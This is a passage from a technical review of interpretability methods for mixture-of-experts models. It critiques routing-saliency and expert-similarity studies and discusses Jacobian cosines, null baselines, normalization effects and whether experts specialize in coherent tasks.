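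The control had nine successes in the most salient regions alone, compared with one in the entire main experiment. The two experiments must have applied or counted gentle changes differently, and the paper doesn't explain where the denominators of 27 and 31 come from. The 300-fold ratio depends on the main experiment's single success, and it would be 23 if the gentle rate were 4.3%.

The other success rates are also hard to reconcile. The main experiment's overall rate was 79.0% of 300 pairs, but aggressive changes alone supposedly succeeded in 99.7%. The overall rate may count only the one change that RPATH's search finally chose for each pair.

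More seriously, the two categories differ in size as well as in kind. Setting a stretch of temperatures near 30 degrees to zero moves the series much further than smoothing it does, so the gap may show only that large changes affect routing more than small ones. Testing whether the router responds to structure would require scaling the smoothing, the noise and the reversal to move the series by the same distance.

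Abraha and Lucet report that masking with zeros and masking with the mean produced saliency maps that differed by less than 5% in 92% of cases, yet they classify zeros as an aggressive mask and the mean as a gentle one. Both can be true if the two masks produce maps of the same shape but effects of very different sizes. If the series had been normalized, zero would be the mean, and classifying the two masks differently would make little sense. This is another hint that the model received raw data.

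Abraha and Lucet also tested stability by adding random noise with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.1. They count a layer as stable if the noise doesn't change the set of experts used across the whole series, and they report an average stability of 0.968. But the series has 96 readings and each reading uses two experts, so that set may well include all eight experts. Individual readings could then switch experts without lowering the measured stability.

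### Whether the experts agree

The three experts with the highest routing weights came from layers 0, 6 and 9 for every Weather series and from layers 0, 8 and 11 for every transformer series. The study therefore never compared two experts in the same layer, the ones that might divide the work between them. RPATH's weights would be unsuitable for that comparison anyway, because the weights of the two selected experts in a layer add up to one. As long as both experts stay selected, their weights change by the same amount and their maps are identical.

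The average of 0.677 also hides large differences between layers. For the transformer data, the maps from layers 8 and 11 had a mean IoU of 0.842, but layer 0 had only 0.496 with layer 8 and 0.536 with layer 11. These two layer pairs with layer 0 account for 160 of the 300 comparisons, and their average is about midway between 0.677 and the 0.339 for random maps. An earlier table shows almost the same overlap for all five datasets (0.671 to 0.682), which Abraha and Lucet take as evidence that consensus is a property of the architecture. Their later breakdown has the same overall average, but its values range from 0.533 to 0.885, which undermines that argument.

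Routers in different layers would respond to many of the same windows even if each had learned independently. Masking a window changes the hidden states, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its update, carries that change to later layers.

Abraha and Lucet tested the residual-stream explanation by assuming that the effect should weaken with distance, so that neighbouring layers agree most. Agreement did fall with distance (a correlation of −0.440), but there were exceptions. Layers 0 and 9 had an IoU of 0.907, while layers 0 and 8 had 0.496, and layers 0 and 6 agreed slightly more than layers 8 and 11. Both exceptions compare a pair of layers from Weather with a pair from the transformer data. Within the transformer data, the closest pair did agree most, as the explanation predicts. Within Weather, agreement was high at every distance, but the Weather maps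 had failed the control.

Abraha and Lucet also added noise to the hidden states at layers 0, 4 and 8 and measured how the routing weights changed in later layers. The last layer's weights changed more than twice as much as those of other layers, wherever the noise was added. In the other layers, the effect grew with distance for noise from layers 0 and 4 and shrank for noise from layer 8. This is evidence against a steady decay, but a disturbance that grows as it travels would also reach several routers and make their maps overlap. They conclude that the overlap comes from a combination of shared propagation, the type of data and what each layer's router has learned.

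Their other reply is a control in which they replaced the learned router with random selection or with equal weights for all experts. The IoU fell from 0.673 to 0.000, and they argue that consensus must therefore come from the learned router and not just from prominent features of the input. But equal weights can't change with the input, so the saliency is zero by construction. Random selection doesn't depend on the input either. If the maps had merely disagreed, I would expect an IoU close to the 0.339 for random maps, so a value of exactly zero suggests that there were no salient readings to compare, as with the uniform maps. An untrained router would be a more informative control because it responds to the input but has learned nothing about it.

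Finally, Abraha and Lucet looked for consensus in other models. A larger Time-MoE model had a higher IoU, 0.804, and a similar stability gap. *Moirai-MoE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave a different result. Its small version has six layers with 32 experts each, and its router assigns experts by the distance between the hidden state and cluster centres computed in advance. Its IoU was 0.417, and even gentle changes altered the routing of every series, though only about 20% of individual expert selections changed.

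Abraha and Lucet conclude that consensus is a general property of mixture-of-experts models and that learned routers make routing stable. But an IoU of 0.417 is not far above the 0.339 for random maps on Time-MoE, and they acknowledge that the models differ in several ways at once. Moirai-MoE also combines 16 readings into each token, so a series of 96 readings has only six tokens. Even a narrow mask changes a whole token, which makes the maps coarser.

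The evidence that consensus makes forecasts more reliable is weak. After adjusting for the datasets' different scales, Abraha and Lucet found practically no overall correlation between IoU and forecast error. Higher consensus was associated with significantly lower error within only one of the seven datasets. Zeroing the 20 most salient readings increased the error in 91 of 140 series, but they didn't zero 20 other readings for comparison, which a deletion test needs.

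The results also don't rule out specialization. Shi and colleagues found that Time-MoE uses different experts for different datasets, which they interpret as specialization in distinct knowledge. In *AME-TS*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) are less confident and describe expert specialization under standard routing as "weakly identified" in time-series models. An expert could specialize in one type of series even if the routers in several layers respond to the same windows within each series. RPATH's results fit this possibility, since the experts with the highest weights were in different layers for Weather and for transformers.

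## Comparing experts by their sensitivity

An expert's saliency profile is its list of feature scores. Two experts respond to different features if their profiles differ by more than chance would explain. Common ways of comparing profiles can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of experts.

### One pair of experts, two answers

Suppose expert A has the sensitivity profile (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) over three features and expert B has (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), where each number is a feature's share of the expert's total sensitivity. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Here the dot product is 0.41 and the lengths are 0.678 and 0.616, so the cosine is 0.98 and the experts seem almost identical.

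Since much of this similarity comes from what the profiles have in common, one might first subtract their mean, (0.55, 0.3, 0.15). That leaves (0.05, 0, −0.05) for A and (−0.05, 0, 0.05) for B, which have a cosine of −1. This value gives no information about how A and B differ, because any two different profiles have a cosine of −1 after their mean is subtracted. The mean lies halfway between them, so subtracting it leaves (A − B)/2 and (B − A)/2, which point in opposite directions.

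The effect is weaker with more experts. If the profiles have equal lengths after the subtraction, the average cosine over all pairs of E experts is −1/(E − 1), which is −0.14 for eight experts and −0.02 for 60. In a large layer, subtracting the mean can therefore help find experts that deviate from the average in similar ways. For experts that share a frozen network, *FlyPrompt* (2026) similarly removes that network's contribution before comparing the experts' representations.

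For a single pair, the plain differences are more informative. Moving 10% of A's sensitivity from x1 to x3 would turn its profile into B's. To judge whether this difference is large, one can compute A's profile separately on two halves of the test inputs. If A's two profiles also differ by about 10%, the data don't show that A and B respond differently.

### Signed Jacobians and unsigned profiles

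We can also compare two experts by flattening each one's Jacobian into a vector and computing the cosine similarity of the two vectors. For models with a single output, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) show in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* that the cosine of the two gradients is the correlation between the changes in the two outputs when we repeatedly add a little random noise to the input. The cosine depends on the units of the features, so they recommend standardizing the features first.

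When experts have several outputs, the flattened Jacobian also reflects which outputs respond. Suppose A and B both respond only to x1, but A changes its first output and B its second. The flattened Jacobians are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), with a cosine of 0 because the experts change different outputs. The column lengths are (1, 0) for both experts, with a cosine of 1 because they use the same feature.

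The two measures differ most for experts that have learned nothing. If the entries of two Jacobians are independent random numbers with a mean of zero, positive and negative products cancel, so the cosine of the Jacobians is close to zero. Its standard deviation is 1/√D for D entries, or about 0.0005 for experts with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs. The cosine of the two profiles is about 0.9998 for the same experts, because each column's length combines 2,048 entries, which makes all the columns nearly the same length.

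In simulations in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018), the cosine of two random vectors fell quickly to zero as the dimension grew, while noisy copies of one shared vector stayed similar. If the shared part and the noise are equally large, the cosine approaches 0.5. So in high dimensions, a clearly positive cosine is good evidence that two experts share something, but a cosine near zero is weak evidence that they specialize.

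Two experts whose gradients have a cosine of zero can still be interchangeable on real data. For example, if x1 and x2 are the readings of two thermometers on the same roof, the functions 2·x1 and 2·x2 give the same output whenever the readings match, even though their gradients, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are orthogonal. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same problem for classifiers that have orthogonal weights but make identical decisions on the data.

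Ross and colleagues suggest projecting the gradients onto the directions in which the data vary. The thermometer readings vary only along (1, 1), where both functions have the same slope, so the cosine between the projected gradients is 1. The problem also appeared in their experiments on a dataset of mushrooms, where networks trained to have orthogonal gradients still made strongly correlated errors (0.9).

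### Null baselines

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline". To get one, they shuffle the inputs in one of the two datasets, which breaks the correspondence between them, and compute the score again. After K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

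For two saliency profiles, one can instead shuffle the features in one of them. B's three scores have six possible orders, whose cosines with A range from 0.62 to 0.98 and average 0.80. Even a random order tends to give a high cosine, because all the scores are positive. The real order gives the highest cosine, but a random order would match it one time in six, so three features are too few to establish similarity.

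Shuffling features is an easy baseline to beat. Because the default saliency score includes each feature's standard deviation, a direction of the hidden state that varies a lot tends to score highly for any expert, trained or not. A stricter test is to replace the experts' weights with random starting values, keep the rest of the model, and repeat the whole calculation on the same inputs. Any similarity or lack of similarity that also appears between these untrained experts doesn't come from anything the experts learned.

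It's hard to guess how similar trained networks should be. Ross and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular datasets from different random starting points. The average squared cosine of the networks' gradients was between 0.8 and 1. Adding a penalty for similar gradients reduced it to 0 on four datasets and 0.3 on the fifth, and the networks classified test data at least as well as before.

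*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) describes a case where gradients differ without any penalty. Two simple two-layer networks are trained on the same data from different starting points, and the data don't vary in ℓ directions of the input space. The paper proves that, within those directions, the cosine between the two networks' gradients is very likely to be at most of order 1/√ℓ, because training barely changes the weights there and the gradients still reflect the random starting values. Networks that learn the same task can therefore have gradients that are almost parallel or, in the unused directions, almost orthogonal. In the film reviews used in the paper, about 6,000 of the 32,000 dimensions captured practically all the variation.

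The comparison should also stay within one layer. Experts in the same layer receive the same input vector, so a given column refers to the same feature in each expert's Jacobian. In another layer, the same position in the vector may represent something else or vary by a different amount.

Searching across layers also increases the risk of a chance match. Gröger and colleagues show that the highest similarity over many pairs of layers rises with the number of pairs, even for unrelated networks. They correct for this by comparing the highest observed score with the highest score from each shuffle. The same correction is needed when looking for the most similar pair among 60 experts, which form 1,770 pairs.

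### Comparing outputs or weights

Several studies compare experts' outputs instead of how those outputs respond to changes in the input. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) averages the cosine similarity between experts' outputs on the same tokens, which takes much less compute than calculating Jacobians. But adding the same large constant vector to every expert's output pushes this similarity towards 1 without changing any Jacobian.

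*ITC-MoE* (2026) avoids this problem with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which subtracts the average of each output before comparing experts. However, even unrelated outputs have CKA scores above zero. For independent random outputs with d dimensions and n tokens, the expected score is about d/(n + d), or 0.09 for 2,048 dimensions and 20,480 tokens. *Function Over Form* (2026) reports the square root of CKA, which would be about 0.3 in this example, and treats values above 0.1 as excessive similarity. Unrelated experts could therefore exceed that threshold if the sample were small enough.

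Weights are an even less direct guide. For *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, Kim (2026) trained a small language model with eight experts per layer. The mean squared cosine was about 0.0005 between the experts' flattened weight matrices and 0.57 between the outputs of the two experts selected for a token. Kim points out that a zero dot product between two flattened matrices W1 and W2 means only that the trace of W1ᵀW2 (the sum of its diagonal) is zero. So the outputs W1x and W2x can still be similar for a given x. The same limitation applies to flattened Jacobians.

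The mean squared cosine between the experts' weight matrices was about 570 times the value expected by chance, although Kim calls the weights near-orthogonal. Each matrix has about a million entries (2,048 × 512), so independent random matrices of that size would have a mean squared cosine of about one in a million.

Comparing weights can also miss experts that compute the same function. Reordering an expert's hidden units consistently in all its matrices doesn't change what it computes, but it can make the flattened weights look unrelated to the originals. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) found only weak correlations (0.09 to 0.21) between how often two experts run together and how similar their gate projections are, and practically none for the up and down projections. Differences in the order of hidden units may have masked some of the similarity. Jacobians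 don't depend on that order, so they are a better basis for comparing what experts compute.

### Liu's measurements

Feilong Liu has compared expert Jacobians in two preprints. The first, *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering*, used a small synthetic model with eight experts. The inputs and targets were random vectors drawn independently of each other, so the task had no structure for experts to divide among themselves. For each pair of experts, Liu computed the cosine of their exact Jacobians, averaged using the routing weights. Most of the cosines fell between −0.01 and 0.015.

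Liu interprets the near-zero cosines between the experts' Jacobians as a decomposition into distinct transformations. But each Jacobian has 64 × 64 entries, and cosines between independent random matrices of that size would have a standard deviation of about 0.016. The reported values are no further from zero than one would expect from untrained experts, which the study didn't test.

In the same preprint, Liu trained three-layer transformers on WikiText. The mean cosine was −0.04 with top-2 routing (standard deviation 0.24) and 0.07 with soft routing (standard deviation 0.56). Although these means seem to confirm the synthetic result, a standard deviation of 0.56 implies that many pairs of experts must have been strongly aligned or strongly opposed, and the soft-routing mean is close to zero only because their cosines cancel.

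*Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization* (Liu, 2026) extends the comparison to two pretrained models, Mixtral-8x7B (eight experts per layer) and Qwen1.5-MoE (60 per layer). It covers three layers of each model and two collections of text with over 16,000 tokens each. The table shows the mean over pairs of experts for each collection.

| Model and layer | Jacobian cosine, text 1 | Jacobian cosine, text 2 | Subspace distance, text 1 | Subspace distance, text 2 |
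| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral, layer 3 | 0.085 | 0.064 | 2.06 | 2.13 |
| Mixtral, layer 16 | 0.068 | 0.062 | 2.54 | 2.51 |
| Mixtral, layer 29 | 0.034 | 0.041 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| Qwen, layer 3 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 2.50 | 2.44 |
| Qwen, layer 16 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 2.42 | 2.38 |
| Qwen, layer 22 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.69 | 2.60 |

The subspace distance compares the experts' inputs. For each expert, Liu multiplied the hidden states by the routing weights and found the five directions in which the result varied most. The distance combines the five angles between two experts' sets of directions. It is 0 if the sets span the same space and 3.51 if they are completely orthogonal, so the values in the table correspond to typical angles of 53 to 69 degrees. Liu concludes that the experts compute unrelated functions on partly overlapping kinds of input.

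The preprint doesn't compare the Jacobian similarities with a baseline of random or untrained experts. The appendices list the models, the amount of text and the batch size, but don't explain how Liu computed the Jacobians of the pretrained models. The method matters because a Jacobian for one Mixtral expert has nearly 17 million entries, and computing it exactly for a single token takes 4,096 backward passes.

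The similarities for Qwen had a standard deviation of 0.023 to 0.024, whereas full Jacobians with independent random entries would give about 0.0005. Random vectors with one entry per input feature would give closer values: 0.022 for Qwen, which has 2,048 input features, and 0.016 for Mixtral, which has 4,096. Liu reports 0.016 to 0.021 for Mixtral. The calculation may have reduced each Jacobian to a single row, for example by differentiating the sum of the outputs. Alternatively, the real Jacobians may concentrate their sensitivity in relatively few directions, which makes chance similarities larger.

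The Qwen result could therefore come from unrelated random vectors. In Mixtral, the mean similarity is around two to four times the standard deviation, which suggests that its experts share a small part of their sensitivity. Liu describes both models as showing "strong functional decorrelation", but Mixtral's above-zero similarity is more informative.

Both preprints average the signed Jacobians before comparing them, so entries with opposite signs cancel, which can completely change the cosine between two experts. Suppose expert A's gradient is (1, 5) at one input and (1, −5) at another, while expert B's is (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). The cosine is 0.92 at each input, but the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a cosine of −1. Computing the cosine at each input and then averaging would avoid this.

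The choice of inputs can also make identical experts look different. The expert x1·x2 has gradient (0.1, 3) at the input (3, 0.1) and gradient (3, 0.1) at the input (0.1, 3), and the cosine between these gradients is 0.07. If the router sends each of two copies of this expert a different one of these kinds of input, averaging the gradients with routing weights would make the copies look almost unrelated. In the second preprint, the main formula gives every input equal weight, but according to the appendix on the small transformer, Liu weighted the Jacobians by routing. Comparing experts on identical inputs with equal weights is safest, even though some of those inputs may be unfamiliar to one of the experts.

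The subspace distances need a baseline too. Qwen routes each token to four of its 60 experts, so an expert receives about 1,100 of 16,000 tokens on average. Even two random samples of that size would have somewhat different main directions. Repeating the calculation with tokens assigned to experts at random would show how much of the distance comes from sampling.

Liu's two preprints also differ on soft routing. The first claims that similarity stays low under both sparse and soft routing. The second reports "high-alignment peaks" for a three-layer transformer with soft routing and interprets them as a collapse towards redundant experts. The first preprint's own transformer results vary widely, which fits the second account better. Its claim of low similarity probably depends on the synthetic data.

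In the second preprint's small transformers, the mean subspace distance was 2.463 with top-2 routing and 0.480 with soft routing. Part of this gap follows from the way Liu measures distance. Soft routing sends every token to every expert. If the routing weights are nearly equal, the weighted hidden states are nearly the same for all the experts, so their main directions coincide whatever the experts compute. Liu also says that the comparison kept the experts' parameters fixed, but writes in the appendix that each model was trained independently. If the models were trained independently, their experts differ too, and the gap can't be attributed to the routing rule alone.

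Liu suggests using Jacobian similarity to decide which experts to merge or remove. But two experts can be interchangeable on the data even when their Jacobians have a cosine similarity of zero, as in the thermometer example. The first preprint includes the caveat that low similarity doesn't rule out redundancy.

### Shared earlier layers

Experts can have unrelated Jacobians and still depend on the same parts of the model's original input. One reason is that they may respond to the same features by changing different outputs. Another is that all the experts in a layer receive the original input through the same earlier layers.

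Suppose a model's earlier layers compute h1 = 10·x1 and h2 = x2. Expert A has the gradient (1, 3) with respect to the hidden state, and expert B has (3, 1), so A is more sensitive to h2 and B to h1. By the chain rule, the first entry of each gradient is multiplied by 10 when it is taken with respect to the original input. This gives (10, 3) for A and (30, 1) for B, so both experts are more sensitive to x1 than to x2. The cosine similarity between their gradients rises from 0.6 to 0.97.

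The same can happen when the hidden gradients are orthogonal. If B's hidden gradient is (3, −1), its cosine with A's is 0. With respect to the original input, the gradients are (10, 3) and (30, −1), with a cosine of 0.95.

In general, the Jacobian of expert e with respect to the original input x is

J_e(h) · K(x)

where h is the hidden state and K(x) is the Jacobian of everything before the layer. For a given input, K(x) is the same for every expert in the layer. If the earlier layers amplify some features and suppress others, all the experts' profiles will tend to favour the amplified ones.

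This effect makes even untrained experts agree often. If an untrained expert's two hidden sensitivities in the example are independent random numbers from the same normal distribution, it ranks x1 first about 94% of the time, and two such experts agree on the top feature 88% of the time. Any comparison at the original input should therefore include untrained experts placed behind the trained earlier layers.

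Comparing experts at the hidden state removes K(x) from the gradients, but multiplying them by the standard deviations, as the default score does, can bring its effect back. If x1 and x2 both have a standard deviation of 1, then h1 has a standard deviation of 10, and the scaled scores are again (10, 3) and (30, 1). The scaled scores show which features move the experts' outputs most on real data, while the unscaled gradients show how the experts themselves differ.

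Liu's near-zero similarities don't conflict with RPATH's average overlap of 0.677, because the two measure different things. RPATH masked readings in the original series and recorded unsigned changes in routing weights, while Liu compared signed derivatives of the experts' outputs with respect to the hidden state.

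## Experts in language models

An expert in a language model receives a hidden state whose coordinates have no fixed meaning. If we rotate every hidden state and adjust the model's weights to compensate, the model gives the same output for every text. But the columns of the expert's Jacobian change, so the saliency scores may rank different coordinates first. A reader therefore can't interpret a high score for coordinate 1,207 without knowing what that coordinate represents, and it may represent parts of many concepts at once.

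### Directions instead of coordinates

The remedy is to choose a direction v that does have a meaning and compute

J_e(h) v

This vector is the rate at which the expert's output changes as the hidden state h moves along v, and its length is a saliency score for v.

At the input (3, 2), the toy expert with two outputs has a Jacobian with rows (6, 5) and (2, 3). Its column lengths, 6.3 and 5.8, suggest that the expert responds about equally to both coordinates. But if the meaningful concepts lie along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), multiplying the Jacobian by these directions gives (7.6, 3.6) and (1.8, −0.2), with lengths of 8.4 and 1.8. The expert therefore responds strongly to the first concept and weakly to the second, a difference that can't be seen in the column lengths.

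A simple way to get a concept direction is to average the hidden states for texts about the concept and subtract the average for other texts. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts chosen in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each dictionary entry (called a feature or latent) is, and its decoder stores each entry's direction.

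The decoder direction d_f is the right choice for v, because making feature f more active moves the reconstructed hidden state along d_f. Multiplying by the activation z_f gives z_f J_e d_f, a first-order estimate of how much removing the feature would change the output. Lasy and colleagues use the same formula to select features, but with the gradient of the expert's routing margin in place of J_e. They then favour features that raise the margin mainly on tokens the router sends to that expert.

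Each product J_e v takes one forward-mode pass, or two runs of the expert for a central difference. The autoencoders that Lasy and colleagues trained for OLMoE have 32,768 features but keep only 32 active on any token, so scoring the active ones takes 32 passes, compared with 2,048 for a full Jacobian. Inactive features are best left out anyway, since their scores would measure the effect of adding a concept to a context where it may never occur.

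The directions in a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can't all be at right angles, so related features share some of their sensitivity and their scores don't add up to a meaningful total. The reconstruction is also imperfect. The autoencoder left 19% to 23% of the variance unexplained in layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, the only layer tested where individual coordinates predicted routing better than the autoencoder's features did. Applying J_e to the unexplained remainder shows how much of the expert's sensitivity the dictionary misses.

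Elsewhere the features predicted routing well. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier using them predicted which experts run with an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.59 using the same number of raw coordinates and 0.30 using the identity of the token. Lasy and colleagues point out that a linear router can only use information that is linearly available, which is what sparse autoencoders extract. Experts are nonlinear, so directions that predict routing well may not be the right ones for explaining an expert's output.

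### The normalization trap

Most language models normalize the hidden state just before the router and the experts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, give the formula for the four models they study:

N(h) = γ · h / RMS(h)

RMS(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h, and γ is a learned vector that rescales each coordinate. Doubling h also doubles RMS(h), so N(h) stays the same. The derivative along h is therefore zero, however much the expert relies on what h represents. In practice it may be only nearly zero, because software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator.

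For any other direction, the normalization removes the part that points along h. With γ set to 1 and u as the unit vector along h, a small step along v changes N(h) at the rate

(v − (u·v) u) / RMS(h)

The trap is therefore worst for the features that matter most to the hidden state. For example, if h = (10, 1) and a feature along the first coordinate has an activation of 10, the normalized vector is (1.41, 0.14). Removing the feature leaves (0, 1), which normalizes to (0, 1.41). The table compares this change with two ways of predicting it.

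| Method | Change in first coordinate | Change in second coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derivative through the normalization | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| Derivative with RMS(h) held fixed | −1.41 | 0 |
| Feature removed, vector normalized again | −1.41 | +1.27 |

When a feature makes up much of the hidden state, the ordinary derivative misses nearly all of the effect of removing it. Holding RMS(h) fixed, as Li and colleagues do in their analysis of routers, captures the loss of the feature but not how normalization then scales up the rest of the hidden state. For such a feature, it's safest to remove it, normalize again and run the expert. For weak features, all three methods give nearly the same result.

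Starting from the normalized vector avoids the cancellation, but the score then describes an input that the expert never receives in the running model. With γ set to 1, every vector that reaches the expert has the same length, and a step along the normalized vector changes that length.

Dividing by RMS(h) also lowers the scores of tokens with large hidden states. Li and colleagues found that the first token of a text behaves differently from the others, and they suspect this is partly because expert-layer outputs are unusually large at that position. They report results for the first token separately, and it is sensible to do the same with saliency scores.

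### Scores for earlier tokens

Readers would often prefer a score for each word of the prompt. But earlier words can reach an expert only through attention. In a simplified model with one attention head and no normalization, the hidden state at position i is

h_i = t_i + Σ_p A_ip M t_p

where t_p is the embedding of token p, A_ip is the attention weight from position i to position p, and M is a fixed matrix. With the attention weights held fixed, the expert's Jacobian with respect to an earlier token is A_ip J_e M. If the weights for two earlier tokens are 0.7 and 0.1, equal steps in their embeddings give the first token exactly seven times the score of the second, for every expert in the layer. The ranking comes entirely from attention.

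With several attention heads, the ranking can differ between experts because each head may carry different information. If the attention weights can change in response to the perturbation, the scores also include shifts in attention that the expert did not cause. It is clearer to first find the directions in the hidden state that the expert responds to, and then find which tokens and components produced them.

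Li and colleagues provide a version of the second stage for routers. If RMS(h) is held fixed, an expert's router score is a sum of sub-scores, one for each component that added to the hidden state (the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers). A component that adds the same amount to every expert's score can't affect which experts are chosen, so Li and colleagues measure a component's influence by how much its sub-scores vary between experts.

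Li and colleagues applied this to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using the first 32 tokens of web texts. In OLMoE, the token's own embedding had a strong direct influence on the router in the first two layers, but this influence then fell rapidly. From the fifth layer on, earlier expert layers usually influenced the router more than attention layers did. Two expert layers had an unusually large effect on routing throughout the rest of the model, which they traced to one expert in each layer.

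Sub-scores count only direct contributions. If an attention layer brings in a word and a later expert acts on it, the expert's output counts toward the expert's sub-score, not the attention layer's. Cutting the texts to 32 tokens also leaves attention little context to bring in. So the result doesn't show that context matters little to routing, but it does show why a token score deep in the model is hard to interpret. The router and the expert receive the same vector, and much of that vector comes from earlier experts.

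### Narrow tasks or mixed collections

Averaging an expert's sensitivities over many inputs assumes that the expert does roughly the same thing on all of them. Other methods of studying experts give reason to doubt this.

Herbst and colleagues make the best case that experts are coherent. They first tested whether single neurons represent single concepts, across 12 models and 58 concepts such as parts of speech, LaTeX and code. For each concept, they trained classifiers on the activations of a few neurons. One neuron was often enough in a mixture-of-experts model, while conventional models needed more. The advantage was largest for models that run a small fraction of their experts. The comparison somewhat favours experts, because the researchers took the best result across all layers and experts, and a mixture-of-experts model has many more candidates. They also tested each expert only on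 tokens that the router had selected for it.

They then had a language model label every expert in 14 layers of three models. They gave it the 20 passages where each expert's contribution, measured by the length of g_e f_e, was largest, along with the words the expert promoted at those peaks. The labels describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, completing chemical suffixes or continuing patent citations. A second model used each label to distinguish 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were, and most labels reached an F1 above 0.8.

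Herbst and colleagues also ran what they call a causal check on 30 experts in OLMoE. They wrote new prompts from each label and ranked the experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the predicted target word. The labelled expert was usually first or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is automatically in the top eight. The control is more informative. On prompts written for other experts, the router didn't select the labelled expert in 80% of cases. The check supports the labels as descriptions of when an expert runs and what it promotes, but it doesn't show what would happen without the expert, because the researchers didn't remove it.

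Lasy and colleagues conclude instead that each expert handles a set of unrelated, fine-grained features. For each expert, they took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted its selection and sorted the features' written explanations into about 50 groups by meaning. A coherent expert would have all 20 in one group. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment to groups of equal size. One expert, for example, covered both C preprocessor directives and spices and herbs.

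They suggest two causes. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering. Training also pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, so if a batch covers few topics, the router has to split each topic among many experts.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small models to compress and reconstruct 100 artificial features. With the total size held constant, models with more experts packed fewer features into each dimension, so each feature was cleaner. This seems at first to support the opposite view, but Lasy and colleagues reply that the result concerns what happens inside an expert. Features in different experts can't interfere, so the router can reduce interference by grouping features that rarely occur together in the same expert. An expert can therefore represent each of its features cleanly even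 if they are an odd mix.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies sampled and scored their examples. Herbst and colleagues chose passages where an expert's contribution peaked, while Lasy and colleagues tried to cover everything the router sends to that expert. An expert with one strong use and many weaker ones would look narrow in the first study and mixed in the second. The F1 scores aren't comparable either. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, always answering yes gives 0.67, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Lasy and colleagues used 15% positive examples, for which always answering yes gives 0.26. On that test, their explanations scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, while explanations from Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 and 0.31.

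Two studies from November 2026 help explain how both views can be partly right. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The encoder is linear apart from a constant and a final cutoff, so each feature's activation splits exactly into contributions from the experts that ran. They counted an expert as dominating a feature if it supplied at least 20% of the feature's activation on average. Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominating expert, and 85% to 93% had one or two.

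Some experts in layer 30 were coherent. For expert 50, 86.7% of the sampled features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of those sampled from the other experts. For another expert, 78.1% concerned geometry. But expert 72 combined algorithms with physical fitness, much like the combinations Lasy and colleagues describe. Zhuo and colleagues report such shares for only four experts, all chosen as examples. Their autoencoders have about a million features each, so they could learn separate versions of one concept for different experts, which would exaggerate the separation. Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer, while the models of Lasy and colleagues have 32 and 64, so each Qwen3 expert may have fewer topics to cover.

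*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* looks for specialization in individual neurons rather than whole experts. It scores each neuron by its activation, its expert's routing weight and the length of the vector it writes. In six models, the researchers selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer for subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples on different subjects shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

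The neurons specific to a subject were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. Experts with a clear surplus of these neurons made up 13% to 23% of all experts but held 66% to 83% of the neurons. The router also tended to send more of that subject's text to them. A subject can therefore have preferred experts even though few experts serve only one subject. Part of what the study calls specialization concerns format, since multiple-choice questions and ordinary text on the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons.

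### Averaging within clusters

The neuron results matter for saliency because an expert's Jacobian is a sum over its neurons. If neuron i has activation a_i(x) and writes the vector w_i, then

f_e(x) = Σ_i a_i(x) w_i

J_e(x) = Σ_i w_i ∇a_i(x)ᵀ

Different texts activate different neurons, so they can give the same expert very different Jacobians. Suppose an expert like Qwen's expert 72 has these sensitivities along four directions:

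| Inputs | Loop condition | Array | Muscle | Exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitness | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Average of both | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The average describes an expert that responds moderately to all four concepts, but no input produces that profile. If 90% of the tokens were about algorithms, the average would be (5.4, 3.6, 0.7, 0.3), and the fitness use would look like noise.

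Clustering the inputs before averaging is a possible remedy. It's a proposal rather than an established method, and none of the studies above tests it on sensitivity profiles. It could work as follows:

1. Collect tokens that the router sends to the expert and record their active autoencoder features.
2. Group the tokens by those features, using half of the data.
3. Compute the default saliency score separately within each group, for a fixed set of directions.
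4. Use the group averages to predict the profiles of individual tokens in the other half.
5. Keep the groups only if they predict better than a single average and better than random groups of the same sizes.

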